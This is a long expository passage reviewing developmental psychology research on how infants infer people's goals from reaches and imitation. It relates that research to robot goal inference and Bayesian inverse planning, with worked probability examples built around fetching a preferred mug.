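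Ganglmayer and colleagues suggested that the videos are too bare. They show only two objects and a hand that enters from the edge of the frame, filmed from above. Some studies that filmed the whole person have found that infants look to the same object, but not consistently. For example, 21-month-olds looked to the object on the first test trial but were at chance on the second, and two-year-olds favoured neither the object nor the old place. Ganglmayer and colleagues also considered whether American infants had done better because they watch more television than European infants. They thought this unlikely to be the main cause, because the adults they tested had plenty of experience with screens.

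They also suggest that the demonstrations matter. In work by Paulus and colleagues, children watched an agent walk to the same goal several times, with the goal's position changing occasionally, and then looked ahead to the goal. Varied layouts helped the robot policies in the same way.

### Why the two measures disagree

Different samples and videos can't fully explain the conflict, because the two measures can disagree within the same infants. Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, showed 24 nine-month-olds a fish that swam behind a round screen and came out beside one of two toys. After eight trials, they swapped the toys.

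The infants' looking times suggest that they had learned which toy the fish went to. They looked for 9.6 seconds when the fish went to the new toy and 7.3 seconds when it went to the old one, and 19 of the 24 infants looked longer when it went to the new toy. But on the first test trial, while the fish was still behind the screen, only six infants looked ahead to the old toy in its new position. Nine looked to the old place, and the other nine made no prediction in time. All six who predicted the old toy were among the 19 who looked longer when the fish went to the new one. The infants had looked equally at both toys after the swap, so they had probably noticed the change.

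These numbers are small. Each infant gave only one usable prediction, and the researchers excluded another 19 infants. A second experiment collected more predictions from five age groups of 24 people each.

| Age | Gaze shifts that anticipated the familiar object | Gaze shifts that anticipated the old place |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 48% |
| 12 months | 27% | 42% |
| 24 months | 42% | 40% |
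| 36 months | 58% | 27% |
| Adults | 59% | 15% |

Children therefore did not predict reaches to the same object more often than reaches to the same place until around age three, long after infants begin to look longer when a person reaches for a different object.

The simplest explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Once the fish or hand has arrived, the infant has all the information and unlimited time to compare it with what came before. To look ahead correctly, the infant has to remember the object, find it in its new position and hold back a well-practised eye movement to the old one, within a second or two. In line with this, 15-month-olds in one study took longer to start looking towards the goal object than towards the old place.

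Daum and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that looking time mainly reflects the brain's ventral visual pathway, which processes what an object is, while predictive gaze mainly reflects the dorsal pathway, which processes where it is. Their experiments measured only eye movements, so they do not test this explanation directly.

On either explanation, the infants register which object an action was directed at but still predict from habit, much like the robot policy π0.5 with its moved wine bottle. A sceptic can instead explain the disagreement by saying that looking times never measured goals.

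### The two missing test events

A gap in Woodward's design supports the sceptical explanation. After the swap, the new toy is always in the old place, so the hand can reach it only by the old path. The test therefore cannot show whether infants respond to the new toy itself or to its combination with a familiar movement.

In *The pupil collaboration*, Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023) habituated 30 nine-month-olds to a hand that moved to one of two toys, then showed each infant all four combinations of path and toy once, in random order. If infants attribute a goal, they should look longer whenever the hand goes to the new toy, whichever path it takes.

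How long the infants looked at the whole scene did not depend on the toy or the path. The four average looking times were all between 5.3 and 5.8 seconds, excluding five infants who had sat through the maximum of 20 habituation trials.

The researchers then measured what share of this time the infants spent looking at each of the two places.

| Test event | Part of Woodward's test? | Share of looking at the old place | Share of looking at the new place |
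|---|---|---|---|
| Old path, old toy | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Old path, new toy | Yes | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| New path, old toy | Yes | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| New path, new toy | No | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Infants looked reliably more at the old place than at the new one when the hand took the old path, but had no reliable preference when it took the new path. Sirois and colleagues conclude that looking mainly followed the familiar path, whichever toy was there. But on both paths, the average share of looking was about 0.31 for the place the hand went to and 0.20 for the other place, which could largely reflect infants watching the hand. The first second of the movement gives better evidence that infants had an expectation about place, because they tended to look first towards the side they had got used to, and then follow the hand.

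The absence of any effect of the toy is harder to reconcile with Woodward's interpretation, but it comes from a small study with a modified procedure. The hand started between the toys instead of at one side, and infants saw each event once instead of three times. Another 32 infants started the experiment but did not provide usable data. A study of 30 infants could easily miss an effect of the average size that Kunin and colleagues found. The researchers did check for a decline in looking over the four trials and for an effect on the first trial alone, and found neither.

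They also recorded pupil size, which increases with mental effort and might show when the infants were surprised. Seven teams analysed the same recordings, each using its own method. Two found no significant effects, and the other five reported differing patterns. The pupil data therefore do not establish whether the infants noticed a change of goal.

### Infants too young to reach

Researchers can test where goal attribution comes from by studying infants who can't yet pick things up. In an experiment by Sommerville and colleagues, three-month-olds wore "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys by touching them. Afterwards they looked longer when an actor reached for a different toy, while infants without the training did not. Infants may come to understand reaching by doing it, but *Exploring infant action processing* (Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, 2026) cautions that the training also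 gives them information about causes and regularities, which may matter more than the movement itself.

Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, re-analysed the original data from 650 infants in 30 conditions across eight papers. Eighteen conditions, with 386 infants aged about two to four months, followed Woodward's design. The rest tested whether infants expect people to reach efficiently.

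In Liu and Almeida's supplementary analysis of the toy-swap conditions, infants' preference for looking at the unexpected event depended most on whether the demonstrations made clear if the goal was an object or a place. When the goal was clear, the preference was 3.4 seconds larger (90 percent interval 0.6 to 6.5). The estimated effect of sticky mittens was 1.0 second, with an interval that included zero.

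This fits the logic of the mug problem, but the evidence is limited. Only three conditions, with 60 infants in total, had unambiguous demonstrations. A model that allowed for more similarity between experiments from the same paper gave a larger estimate, 4.8 seconds, but with a wide interval, from −3.7 to 13.6. A formal comparison favoured the simpler model. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023) also argue in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that three-month-olds can infer goals without having reached for things themselves.

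### The rich and lean readings

On the rich reading, infants represent the person's goal. They see the reach as directed at the toy and expect the person to keep pursuing it when it moves. This explains why they look longer at a change of toy than at a change of path, and why three-month-olds seem to do better when the demonstrations rule out a place as the goal. It also explains the results with the rod and claw, if infants don't see these as agents. Daum and colleagues cite studies in which six-month-olds, and even three-month-olds, apparently attributed goals to non-human agents, so the important cue may be that something moves by itself rather than that it looks like a hand.

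The rich reading is harder to reconcile with infants who look ahead to the old place. Its defenders can argue that prediction under time pressure is hard, which the results from adults make plausible. But that does not explain why Sirois and colleagues found no effect of the toy even on looking time.

On the lean reading, infants learn regularities in what they see and need no idea of what anyone wants. For example, they may learn that a hand that has gone left several times will probably go left again. This directly explains why they look to the old place in anticipation. It can also explain Woodward's result, because an infant may associate the hand with one toy and notice when the pairing changes. Infants see hands pick things up every day but rarely see a rod or claw do so, which might be why they track the toy more closely when a hand is involved.

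Sirois and colleagues support the lean reading with CAPRI, a computer model by Gumbsch and colleagues (2021). The model learns what typically happens at the start, middle and end of simple events such as a reach. It looks ahead to the target of a reach, although nobody programmed it to anticipate goals. Theuer, Koch and colleagues (2024) describe how this works and extend the model in *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*.

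At each moment, the model estimates which of four events is under way: a reach, a transport (the hand and object moving together), a random movement or no movement. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(event now | observation) ∝ P(observation | event now) × P(event now | previous event)

The last term is 0.9 if the event stays the same, so the model predicts that the current event will probably continue. It then chooses the gaze that it predicts will leave the least uncertainty about what it will observe next. Looking at an object gives the model a sharper view of it. Once the model identifies a reach, it predicts that the reach will end at the object, so it looks there before the hand arrives.

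The extended model reproduces the ages at which infants start to look ahead: about 7 months when a hand grasps and lifts an object, about 11 months when a claw does the same or a hand only grasps, and about 18 months when a claw only grasps. It matches this pattern by revising its estimate of whether something is an agent based on what that thing does, so a claw that lifts an object starts to count as more hand-like.

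The model shows that anticipatory looks need not involve any representation of a desire. It doesn't settle the argument about Woodward's test, because its simulated world contains only one actor and one object, so expecting a reach for the same object never conflicts with expecting a reach to the same place. Theuer and colleagues leave tasks with two goals, and looking times, to future work. The model also has some of the structure that a defender of the rich reading might want. Its programmers built in the estimate of agency and, during training, supplied the model with the identity of the event under way.

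*The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* describes recent accounts in which infants understand actions by drawing on both their own experience of acting and visible cues, such as an effect on the object.

Comparing infants who saw a person take the only toy in view with infants who saw the person choose between two toys could separate the readings better than the standard swap. Taking the only toy is little evidence that the person prefers it, so infants who represent preferences should form a weaker expectation in that case, whereas infants who only pair hands with toys have less reason to. The studies that Liu and Almeida pooled included such one-toy conditions. The difference was 2.0 seconds in the direction the rich reading predicts, but in the more cautious model its interval ran from −3.5 to 7.1, which is too wide to show which reading is right.

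### A place can also be a goal

A person's goal can be to reach a place rather than an object. Someone may reach to the left because they want to touch that spot, and an observer who expects them to reach left again has understood them correctly. Yet under both readings, expecting the same object tends to count as evidence that an infant understands goals, and expecting the same place as evidence that the infant doesn't.

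Yuen and Hamlin (2025), in *Exploring 3- and 11-month-olds' understanding of social versus nonsocial goals*, allow for both kinds of goal. Their two preregistered studies tested whether infants attribute goals more readily when the goal is social, using looking time for three-month-olds and anticipatory gaze for eleven-month-olds. In preliminary results, 52 three-month-olds showed evidence of attributing location goals only in the social condition, while 36 eleven-month-olds showed it only in the nonsocial condition.

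The samples had not yet reached their target size of 64, and the reversal between the two ages is hard to interpret because each age was tested by a different method. Still, neither group expected the person to reach for the same object, as infants did in Woodward's experiment. If the results hold up, an infant's expectation about the same reach may depend on whom or what the reach is for.

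## What an inferred goal has to include

An observer may correctly work out that a person is reaching for an object rather than a place and still be wrong about the goal. Suppose someone watches a woman take a doll from a shelf and concludes that she wants the doll. She may want that particular doll, or any doll. She may want it for a child to play with, or because its arm needs mending. She may also care how a helper gets it, for instance whether they climb on the furniture. All of these goals fit what the observer saw, but they call for different help when the doll is missing or too high up.

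### One object or any of its kind

A man reaching for a toothbrush at a bathroom sink probably wants his own, but in a shop any toothbrush of the same type would do. Spaepen and Spelke (2007) use this example in *Will any doll do?* to introduce six experiments, five of which tested how specific 12-month-olds take a person's goal to be.

The experiments used an adapted version of Woodward's toy swap. In the first, an actor chose between a doll and a truck. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when she reached for the toy she had previously ignored.

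In the second experiment, the actor also replaced both toys with others of the same kind, out of the infants' sight. Infants who had seen a white male doll and a red tow truck, for example, now saw a black female doll and an orange dump truck. An infant who expected her to reach for one particular doll would have no expectation about these new toys. But the 16 infants still looked longer when she switched from one kind to the other, and the effect was about as strong as with the original toys. Another 12 infants, who first saw two identical toys, looked longer at a different toy of the same kind, so the effect was not due to the two dolls or the two trucks looking alike to infants.

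Next, 20 infants watched the actor repeatedly reach for the same one of two dolls or two trucks. When she switched to the other one, they looked no longer than when she reached for the same one in its new place. The infants might have lost track of which toy was which while a screen hid them, so Spaepen and Spelke ran two more experiments, with 16 infants each, in which the toys moved in full view, and got the same result. The infants apparently took the goal to be "a doll" or "a truck".

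These last three experiments produced null results with small groups, although the infants' responses did differ reliably between the first experiment and the one with two similar toys. The experiments also don't show how broad the infants' categories were. Dolls and trucks differ in many ways, so an infant who expected a reach for a truck might have accepted a boat or even a chair just as readily. Before each test, the actor repeated the same reach to the same spot. If she had reached for the same truck in several places, the infants might have attributed a narrower goal to her.

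Spaepen and Spelke expect that adults would draw a narrower conclusion from the experiment with two dolls, because someone who wanted just any doll would sometimes have taken the other one. In the same way, if a person passes over the blue mug for a month, that is some evidence that they want something more specific than a mug, and a learner that misses this may bring either one. But a goal can also be too narrow. If the red mug breaks, a learner that inferred "that red mug" can't achieve the goal, while one that inferred "a mug" can bring the blue one. A broad default may also suit infants because it lets them apply what they learned from one toothbrush to the next.

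### Approach and avoidance

A person who always takes the ball and leaves the bear may want the ball or want to avoid the bear. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), in *Infants’ representations of others’ goals*, separated these possibilities. One object stayed on stage for every trial, while the object next to it changed each time. In the approach condition, a hand always picked up the permanent object. In the avoidance condition, it always picked up the new one. The hand then broke its pattern on two test trials and kept to it on two others.

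| Infants | Pattern before the test | Looked longer when the pattern broke | Average difference in looking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Hand always takes the permanent object | 14 of 16 | 6.2 seconds |
| 7 months | Hand never takes the permanent object | 4 of 16 | −3.5 seconds |
| 14 months | Hand never takes the permanent object | 9 of 16 | −0.3 seconds |
| 7 months | No hand; permanent object never moves by itself | 14 of 16 | 9.5 seconds |

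The seven-month-olds expected the hand to keep taking an object it had always taken, but they did not expect it to keep leaving an object it had always left. Infants twice their age still showed no sign of the second expectation.

In the condition without a hand, the objects rose and jiggled on hidden wires, and the infants noticed when the one that had always stayed still began to move. This rules out some simple explanations, because it shows that infants can keep track of an object to which nothing happens. All 16 adults who watched videos of the hand predicted that its pattern would continue, and six of the eight who saw the avoidance condition explained their prediction with a negative, such as "never".

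Feiman and colleagues leave open the possibility that infants can represent avoidance. A look of disgust, or a hand that hovered over the object before turning away, might have made the avoidance clearer. They also point out that a bias towards approach makes sense, because at any moment there are far more things a person is not doing than doing, and looking for a purpose behind every omission would be hopeless.

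Some omissions do have a purpose, though. The person in the kitchen may leave the blue mug alone because they like the red one better, or because the blue one belongs to a housemate. The reason makes no difference while the red mug is on the shelf. If the red mug is in the dishwasher, the blue mug is an acceptable substitute in the first case but not in the second.

### A result that never happened

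A demonstration may not show the result the person wants. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do various things with objects. For example, the adult tried three times to hang a loop on a prong but missed, and the loop fell to the table. The children completed the intended acts as often as children who had seen the adult succeed. If they had copied exactly what happened, they would have dropped the loop too.

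In a second experiment, Meltzoff replaced the adult with a mechanical device. Children who watched it fail to pull the ends off a dumbbell-shaped toy did not pull them off themselves. This makes it less likely that the movements alone gave the children the idea, although the strange device may also have distracted them.

Goal inference can thus let a learner succeed where the person it watched failed, but only if the learner recognises the fallen loop as a mistake. A learner that assumed the adult always succeeded would infer that the adult wanted the loop on the table.

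### When the manner matters

People sometimes care about how they achieve a result as well as the result itself. Gergely, Bekkering and Király studied whether infants take this into account in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), using a task devised by Meltzoff. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult bend down and light a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it after pretending to be cold and using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69 percent of the infants who had seen her hands free tried to light the lamp with their heads, compared with 21 percent of those who had seen her holding the blanket. All of them also used their hands.

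Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants consider whether a method makes sense in the person's circumstances. If an adult lights a lamp with her head because her hands are busy, her head is just a convenient tool, and an infant with free hands can ignore that detail. If her hands were free, using her head may matter. Infants need not think about the adult's mind to make this distinction. Gergely argues in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that one-year-olds interpret actions with a system that does not refer to mental states.

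Other researchers have proposed simpler explanations. In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suggested that the odd sight of a woman wrapped in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. They repeated the two original conditions and added two for which the explanations make opposite predictions.

| What the infants saw | Prediction if infants judge the method | Prediction if the blanket distracts them | Infants who copied the head touch |
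|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Many copy | Many copy | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding a blanket | Few copy | Few copy | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding a blanket, after infants had got used to it | Few copy | Many copy | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, with red smiley faces on the table | Many copy | Fewer copy | 8 of 15 |

The infants who got used to the blanket provide the best evidence for distraction. They had played with the wrapped-up adult for five minutes beforehand, long enough to notice that her hands were busy, yet they copied the head touch as often as infants who saw free hands. The effect of the smiley faces was less clear, because the rate of copying did not differ reliably from the rate in either original condition.

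*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reviews another explanation, offered by Paulus and colleagues. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they lean towards the lamp, so they may find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. Consistent with this, they often copied an adult who had a ball under each hand, even though her hands were occupied. But Beisert and colleagues note that this explanation does not account for the infants who had got used to the blanket, since the adult's posture did not match theirs.

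Heimann and colleagues' own two experiments, with 63 children, found no reliable difference between visible and covered hands. Half of the children tested in a laboratory copied the head touch, as did 42 percent of those tested at home or in day care. But the adult did not pretend to be cold, so the children had less reason to think she needed the blanket. Only ten of the laboratory children saw her hands, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Another study they describe found the original difference, but the difference was much weaker when the adult neither spoke to the infants nor looked at them.

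Several laboratories have therefore found the original difference, but it is doubtful that infants' reasoning about the adult's choice causes it. A learner can still use that reasoning. If the person in the kitchen picks up the red mug with their left hand while holding a phone in their right, a robot can probably ignore which hand they used. If they always use both hands when one would be enough, the mug may need careful handling.

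Older children also copy steps that contribute nothing to the result, which psychologists call *overimitation*. In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil argued that children assume an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object are causally necessary. Schachner and Carey (2013) describe a different way to interpret a pointless movement, as a goal in itself. Either interpretation could lead a child to tap a box before opening it. Once children understand that tapping does nothing, those who thought it was necessary should stop, while those who took it to be part of the goal should carry on.

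### Goals the learner cannot conceive of

An observer has good reason to copy an action whose purpose is unclear, because they can only infer goals they can already conceive of. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, gives the example of someone who doesn't know that postal services exist watching a person post a letter. The observer won't consider the goal "get this letter to another city". In Bayesian terms, a goal with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the observer sees. The observer may instead infer the most plausible remaining goal, such as storing paper in a box, and sensibly pursue that wrong goal by using a box closer to home.

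Someone who copies another person posting a letter puts their own letter in the postbox, and it arrives. Uchiyama describes this kind of imitation as turning the observed action itself into a new goal. The copier needs few examples and does not need to know the action's purpose. But they do not know whether the stamp, the colour of the box or the time of day matters, so they may be unable to post a letter in a country where the postboxes look different.

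Uchiyama compares four ways of learning from other people's actions. Goal attribution and theory of mind (reasoning about other people's beliefs and desires) both look for an explanation among known goals. Imitation and what Uchiyama calls "theory of environment" go beyond them. In theory of environment, an observer who can't explain an action suspects that the world works in some way they don't know about, and explores it. Someone puzzled by the postbox might post a letter to their own address and wait.

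This is a short theoretical proposal with no experiments, but its point about unknown goals does not depend on the rest of the proposal. Uchiyama notes that inverse reinforcement learning has the same limitation.

A learner could include "some purpose I don't know about" among its candidate goals, and stay close to the demonstrated actions for as long as that seems likely. Copying would then be part of goal inference rather than an alternative to it. But the learner has to notice that its familiar explanations are inadequate. If it doesn't know about mail, it may not notice this when it sees someone post a letter, because storing paper in a box explains the action quite well.

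### Knowing the goal without helping

A learner that has inferred the right goal may still not use it when the person needs help. In *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, Hobbs and Spelke (2015) first confirmed that 14-month-olds look longer when an actor switches from one toy to another. They then gave other toddlers a chance to help an actor who had reached three times for one of two toys, such as a ball rather than a bear. The toys moved to the child's side of a platform, where the actor could neither see nor reach them. She then held out her hand and asked for help.

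The 18 toddlers handed over a toy in 72 percent of these trials, so they seemed to understand that she wanted something. But on average they gave her the toy she had reached for in 1.3 of four trials and the other toy in 1.6, which is not a reliable difference. Another group watched between 6 and 12 reaches instead of three and did not do reliably better. Two-year-olds gave her the right toy more often than the wrong one, in 2.8 trials compared with 1.6, though not reliably on their first attempt.

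In the last experiment, the actor could see both toys and stretched towards one while she asked for help. The 36 infants, all 14 months old, now tended to give her that toy, about equally often whether she had previously reached for it or for the other one. They therefore appear to have relied on what she was doing at the time rather than on what she had done before.

Hobbs and Spelke suggest that toddlers of this age may not expect a desire to last when the situation changes, may not fully understand what helping involves, or both. The last experiment makes it unlikely that they just wanted to see the actor play with something new. The toddlers may also confuse her tastes with their own. In an earlier study by Repacholi and Gopnik, 14-month-olds gave an adult the food they themselves preferred, while 18-month-olds gave her the food she had shown she liked.

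Three-year-olds have a similar problem with a subtler part of the goal, the effort it takes to reach it. In Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues' *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025), children saw two characters move obstacles while a third was trying to reach an object. They correctly identified the helper as the character who had shortened the third's route. But when they could clear either a short route or a long one themselves, they did not reliably choose the short one. Clearing the long route still lets the character reach the object, but most people would rather not walk further than they have to.

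### Constraints and contexts

People rarely mention most of what they want, because it seldom comes up. The person in the kitchen avoids pouring coffee on the laptop or taking mugs out of other people's hands, but wouldn't think to list avoiding these things as a goal. The goal state "the person has the red mug" leaves out all such unstated preferences.

| New situation | A plan that satisfies "the person has the red mug" | What the person may want |
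|---|---|---|
| A laptop is in the way | Carry the full mug over the keyboard | Take the longer way round |
| A guest is drinking from the red mug | Take it from the guest | Bring a different mug |
| The red mug is dirty | Bring it dirty | Wash it, or bring the blue one |
| It is Saturday, and the red mug is for workdays | Bring the red mug | Bring the blue mug |

A reward function can include such constraints, for example by subtracting a large amount for coffee on the keyboard, and some robot-learning systems write them into a program alongside the goal. But the learner may not be able to infer them from the demonstrations. If no laptop was in the way during the month of mornings, reward functions with and without the keyboard penalty explain the demonstrations equally well. Seeing the person walk around a laptop when they could have reached across it would be more informative, because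 the detour would have no other obvious reason.

The learner also has to decide which people and places a goal applies to. Buresh and Woodward found that infants who have learned one person's goal do not expect a second person to share it, which is sensible when, for example, housemates each have a favourite mug. Sommerville and Crane found that nine-month-olds use someone's earlier actions on an object to interpret later ones in the same room, but not after they and the person have moved to a different room. Whether that is too cautious depends on the goal. Someone's favourite mug at home is probably still their favourite when they sit in the living room, but at the office they may be happy with any mug. A robot that has watched someone choose the red mug in one kitchen every morning for a month could infer either "always wants the red mug" or "wants the red mug at home", and the two goals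 would lead it to act differently when fetching coffee at the office.

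## Computing a goal from observed actions

An observer at the mug shelf may consider several possible goals: the person wants the red mug, any mug, or whichever mug is easiest to reach. *Inverse planning* is a method for calculating how probable each goal is. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and chooses actions. The observer predicts what a sensible person with each goal would do, then compares those predictions with what the person did.

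### The formula

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express the method with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, how probable the goal was before the person moved. It covers only goals that are possible in the environment, so "fetch the green mug" has a prior of zero if there is no green mug. The middle term is the likelihood, how probable the person's actions would be if they had that goal. Multiplying the two for each goal and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the actions.

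The likelihood comes from a model of planning. In their 2005 paper, Baker and colleagues assume that the person chooses each action with probability

P(action | situation, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(situation, action))

Q is the value of the action for someone with that goal. It adds the penalty for the action itself to the expected penalties for everything that follows until the person reaches the goal. Penalties are negative, so the action with the highest value begins the route with the smallest expected total penalty. The likelihood of a whole reach is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

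The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost never make a mistake. This part of the formula is the *rationality model*, the observer's assumption about how well a person turns goals into actions and what errors they make. Because the exponential function is never zero, one odd movement lowers the probability of a goal without ruling it out.

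### A worked example

Suppose a person's hand starts with a red mug three steps to its left and a blue mug three steps to its right. Each step adds a penalty of 1, and the observer considers the mugs equally likely goals.

If the person wants the red mug, moving left first gives a total cost of 3. Moving right first gives a total of 5, because they have to undo that step. Left is therefore better by 2 for someone who wants the red mug, and worse by 2 for someone who wants the blue one. With β at 1, the two likelihoods are

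P(left | red) = e² ÷ (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

P(left | blue) = 1 ÷ (e² + 1) ≈ 0.12

The priors are equal, so after one step to the left, the probability that the person wants the red mug is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.12), or 0.88. A second step to the left is again better by 2 for red and worse by 2 for blue. It raises the odds in favour of red from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

The same movement is weaker evidence if the observer thinks that the person is careless.

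| β | Probability of red after one step left | After two steps | After all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 0.99999 |

When β is 0.1, a person who wants the red mug still moves right 45 percent of the time, so the observer remains unsure even after seeing a complete reach to the red mug. An observer who sets β too high becomes almost certain of the goal after a single step, even though that step might have been a slip.

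The prior matters most when there is little evidence. If β is 1 and the observer started with a probability of only 0.1 that the person wanted the red mug, one step to the left would raise it to 0.45 and two steps to 0.86.

An action is evidence for a goal only if it suits that goal better than the others. If both mugs were to the left of the hand, a step to the left would suit either goal equally well, and the probabilities would not change. Before the swap, every action also suits "the red mug" and "the mug on the left" equally well, because they are the same mug.

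### Using the inferred goal in a new layout

Now suppose that the observer has seen one step to the left when somebody swaps the mugs and the person's hand returns to the middle. The probability of each goal stays the same, but the value of each action changes, and the observer has to plan again. Baker and colleagues' 2005 paper gives a formula for predicting what the person will do:

P(new action | old actions) = the sum, over all goals, of P(new action | goal, new layout) × P(goal | old actions, old layout)

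With β at 1, the person wants the red mug with probability 0.88, and someone who wants it now moves right with probability 0.88. The person wants the blue mug with probability 0.12, and someone who wants that one moves right by mistake with probability 0.12. The observer therefore predicts a move to the right with probability 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79, although it has only seen the person move left.

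A robot that has to fetch the mug itself can assume the person is careless when it infers the goal, then plan the best route it can find to the red mug without copying the person's mistakes. If bringing the wrong mug would be a nuisance, the robot can wait for more evidence first.

The method can handle the new layout because it derives the probabilities of actions from planning, not from a record of past behaviour. Baker and colleagues contrast this with learning from examples what people with each goal usually do. An observer can also infer goals that way, but it takes many observations and works only in an environment that stays the same.

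They tested their own method on 16 adults, who watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. The participants knew the mouse usually took a fairly direct route. In one condition, four runs from different starting points were all direct. In the other, every run went through the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box, even when this meant a detour. The first run was identical in both conditions. After each run, participants predicted which of two routes the mouse would take from a new starting point.

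After the first run, answers in both groups favoured the direct route. In the detour condition, participants then became more confident with every run that the mouse would pass through the middle spot. The model made the same gradual shift. Its prior gave simple goals such as "reach the cheese" a higher probability, but each detour was more probable under "reach the cheese by way of this spot". The researchers adjusted two numbers to put the model's predictions on the participants' rating scale, so the experiment is a better test of the direction of the shift than of its exact size.

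### Comparing the model with people's judgments

The 2009 paper tested the method in more detail, with three experiments on 16, 16 and 23 people from MIT's participant pool. Participants watched dots move around simple mazes and were told that the dots were intelligent aliens pursuing goals.

In the first experiment, the maze had three possible goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped partway through, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they watched an alien travel to a goal up to four times, then predicted its route from a new starting point.

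Baker and colleagues compared participants' ratings with four models:

- The *fixed-goal* model assumes that the alien pursues one goal throughout and treats every detour as an error.
- The *changing-goal* model allows the alien to switch goals after any step, with a set probability.
- The *subgoal* model allows the alien to visit one place on the way to its final goal.
- The *latest-move* rule ignores the earlier path and assumes that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards.

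The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers fitted the models' settings to some of the data and tested them on the rest, so a more flexible model had no automatic advantage.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
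| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model best matched participants' ratings in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did so in the third. The latest-move rule came close in the first two because most of the paths headed fairly directly to one goal, which made the last move a good guide. It was a poor guide in some cases where the wall had a gap. When an alien went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated B less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the shortcut. When the wall had no gap, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same path. Participants still took the ignored shortcut into account at a later point, where the latest moves suited A and B equally well. They rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the latest-move rule gave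 the two almost the same rating.

When the alien then turned clearly towards B, participants quickly changed their minds. The fixed-goal model's estimate did not change quickly, because the model gave all the earlier evidence against B full weight. The model matched the participants best when β was low, because it could account for a change of direction only as carelessness by the alien.

The third experiment is the closest to the swapped-mugs problem because participants had to predict behaviour in a situation they had not seen. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model, which the researchers had to extend for this task, treated a detour as a change of mind, so it predicted more arbitrary changes. Only the subgoal model could infer something that stayed the same from one journey to the next. Its confidence in a subgoal, like the participants', increased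 when the detour was longer and when the alien passed through the same place from several starting points.

An observer therefore needs to consider the right kinds of goals as well as use the right formula. Assuming that a person changed their mind can explain almost any unexpected action, but it does little to help the observer predict what they will do in a new layout. If the person in the kitchen always stops at the sink before taking a mug, an observer that treats the stop as a change of mind will not expect it tomorrow.

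Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose between kinds of goals the same way they choose between particular goals, by judging which best explains the behaviour. In each experiment, the model that gave the aliens' paths the highest probability also best matched the participants' ratings. This is consistent with their suggestion, but the evidence consists of only three comparisons, one from each experiment.

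The high correlations show that the models capture how people judge goals in simple mazes. They don't show that those judgments are right, because the aliens were animations with no goals of their own. Correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so a model can score well while being more or less confident than people are. This may partly explain why the choice of β made little difference in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier report with a nearly identical first experiment. The changing-goal model's correlation with people's ratings stayed between 0.91 and 0.98 as β went from 0.25 to 4. In the mug example, the same increase in β would raise the probability of red after one step from 0.62 to more than 0.999.

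### Do infants expect people to act efficiently?

Inverse planning depends on the assumption that people tend to take efficient routes to their goals. Psychologists have tested whether infants share this assumption.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports the original experiment. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which a small ball jumped over an obstacle to reach a larger ball. Once the infants had got used to this, the obstacle disappeared, and the small ball either made the same jump or went straight to the larger ball. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. A second group had first seen the same jumps with the obstacle out of the way, so that the jumps served no purpose. These infants looked equally long at both events.

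Baker and colleagues' 2005 model gives the same pattern. When the obstacle is in the way, a jump is the most efficient route to the larger ball, so the model infers a simple goal and predicts a straight path once the way is clear. When the obstacle is out of the way, a simple goal doesn't explain the jump. The model instead infers that the ball's goal is to reach the larger ball by a particular curved route, and then assigns about equal probability to the jump and the straight path.

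A simpler possible explanation for the original result is that infants just expect things to move in straight lines when nothing is in the way. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested this by keeping an obstacle in the scene and changing its height. Their three experiments had 20 infants each.

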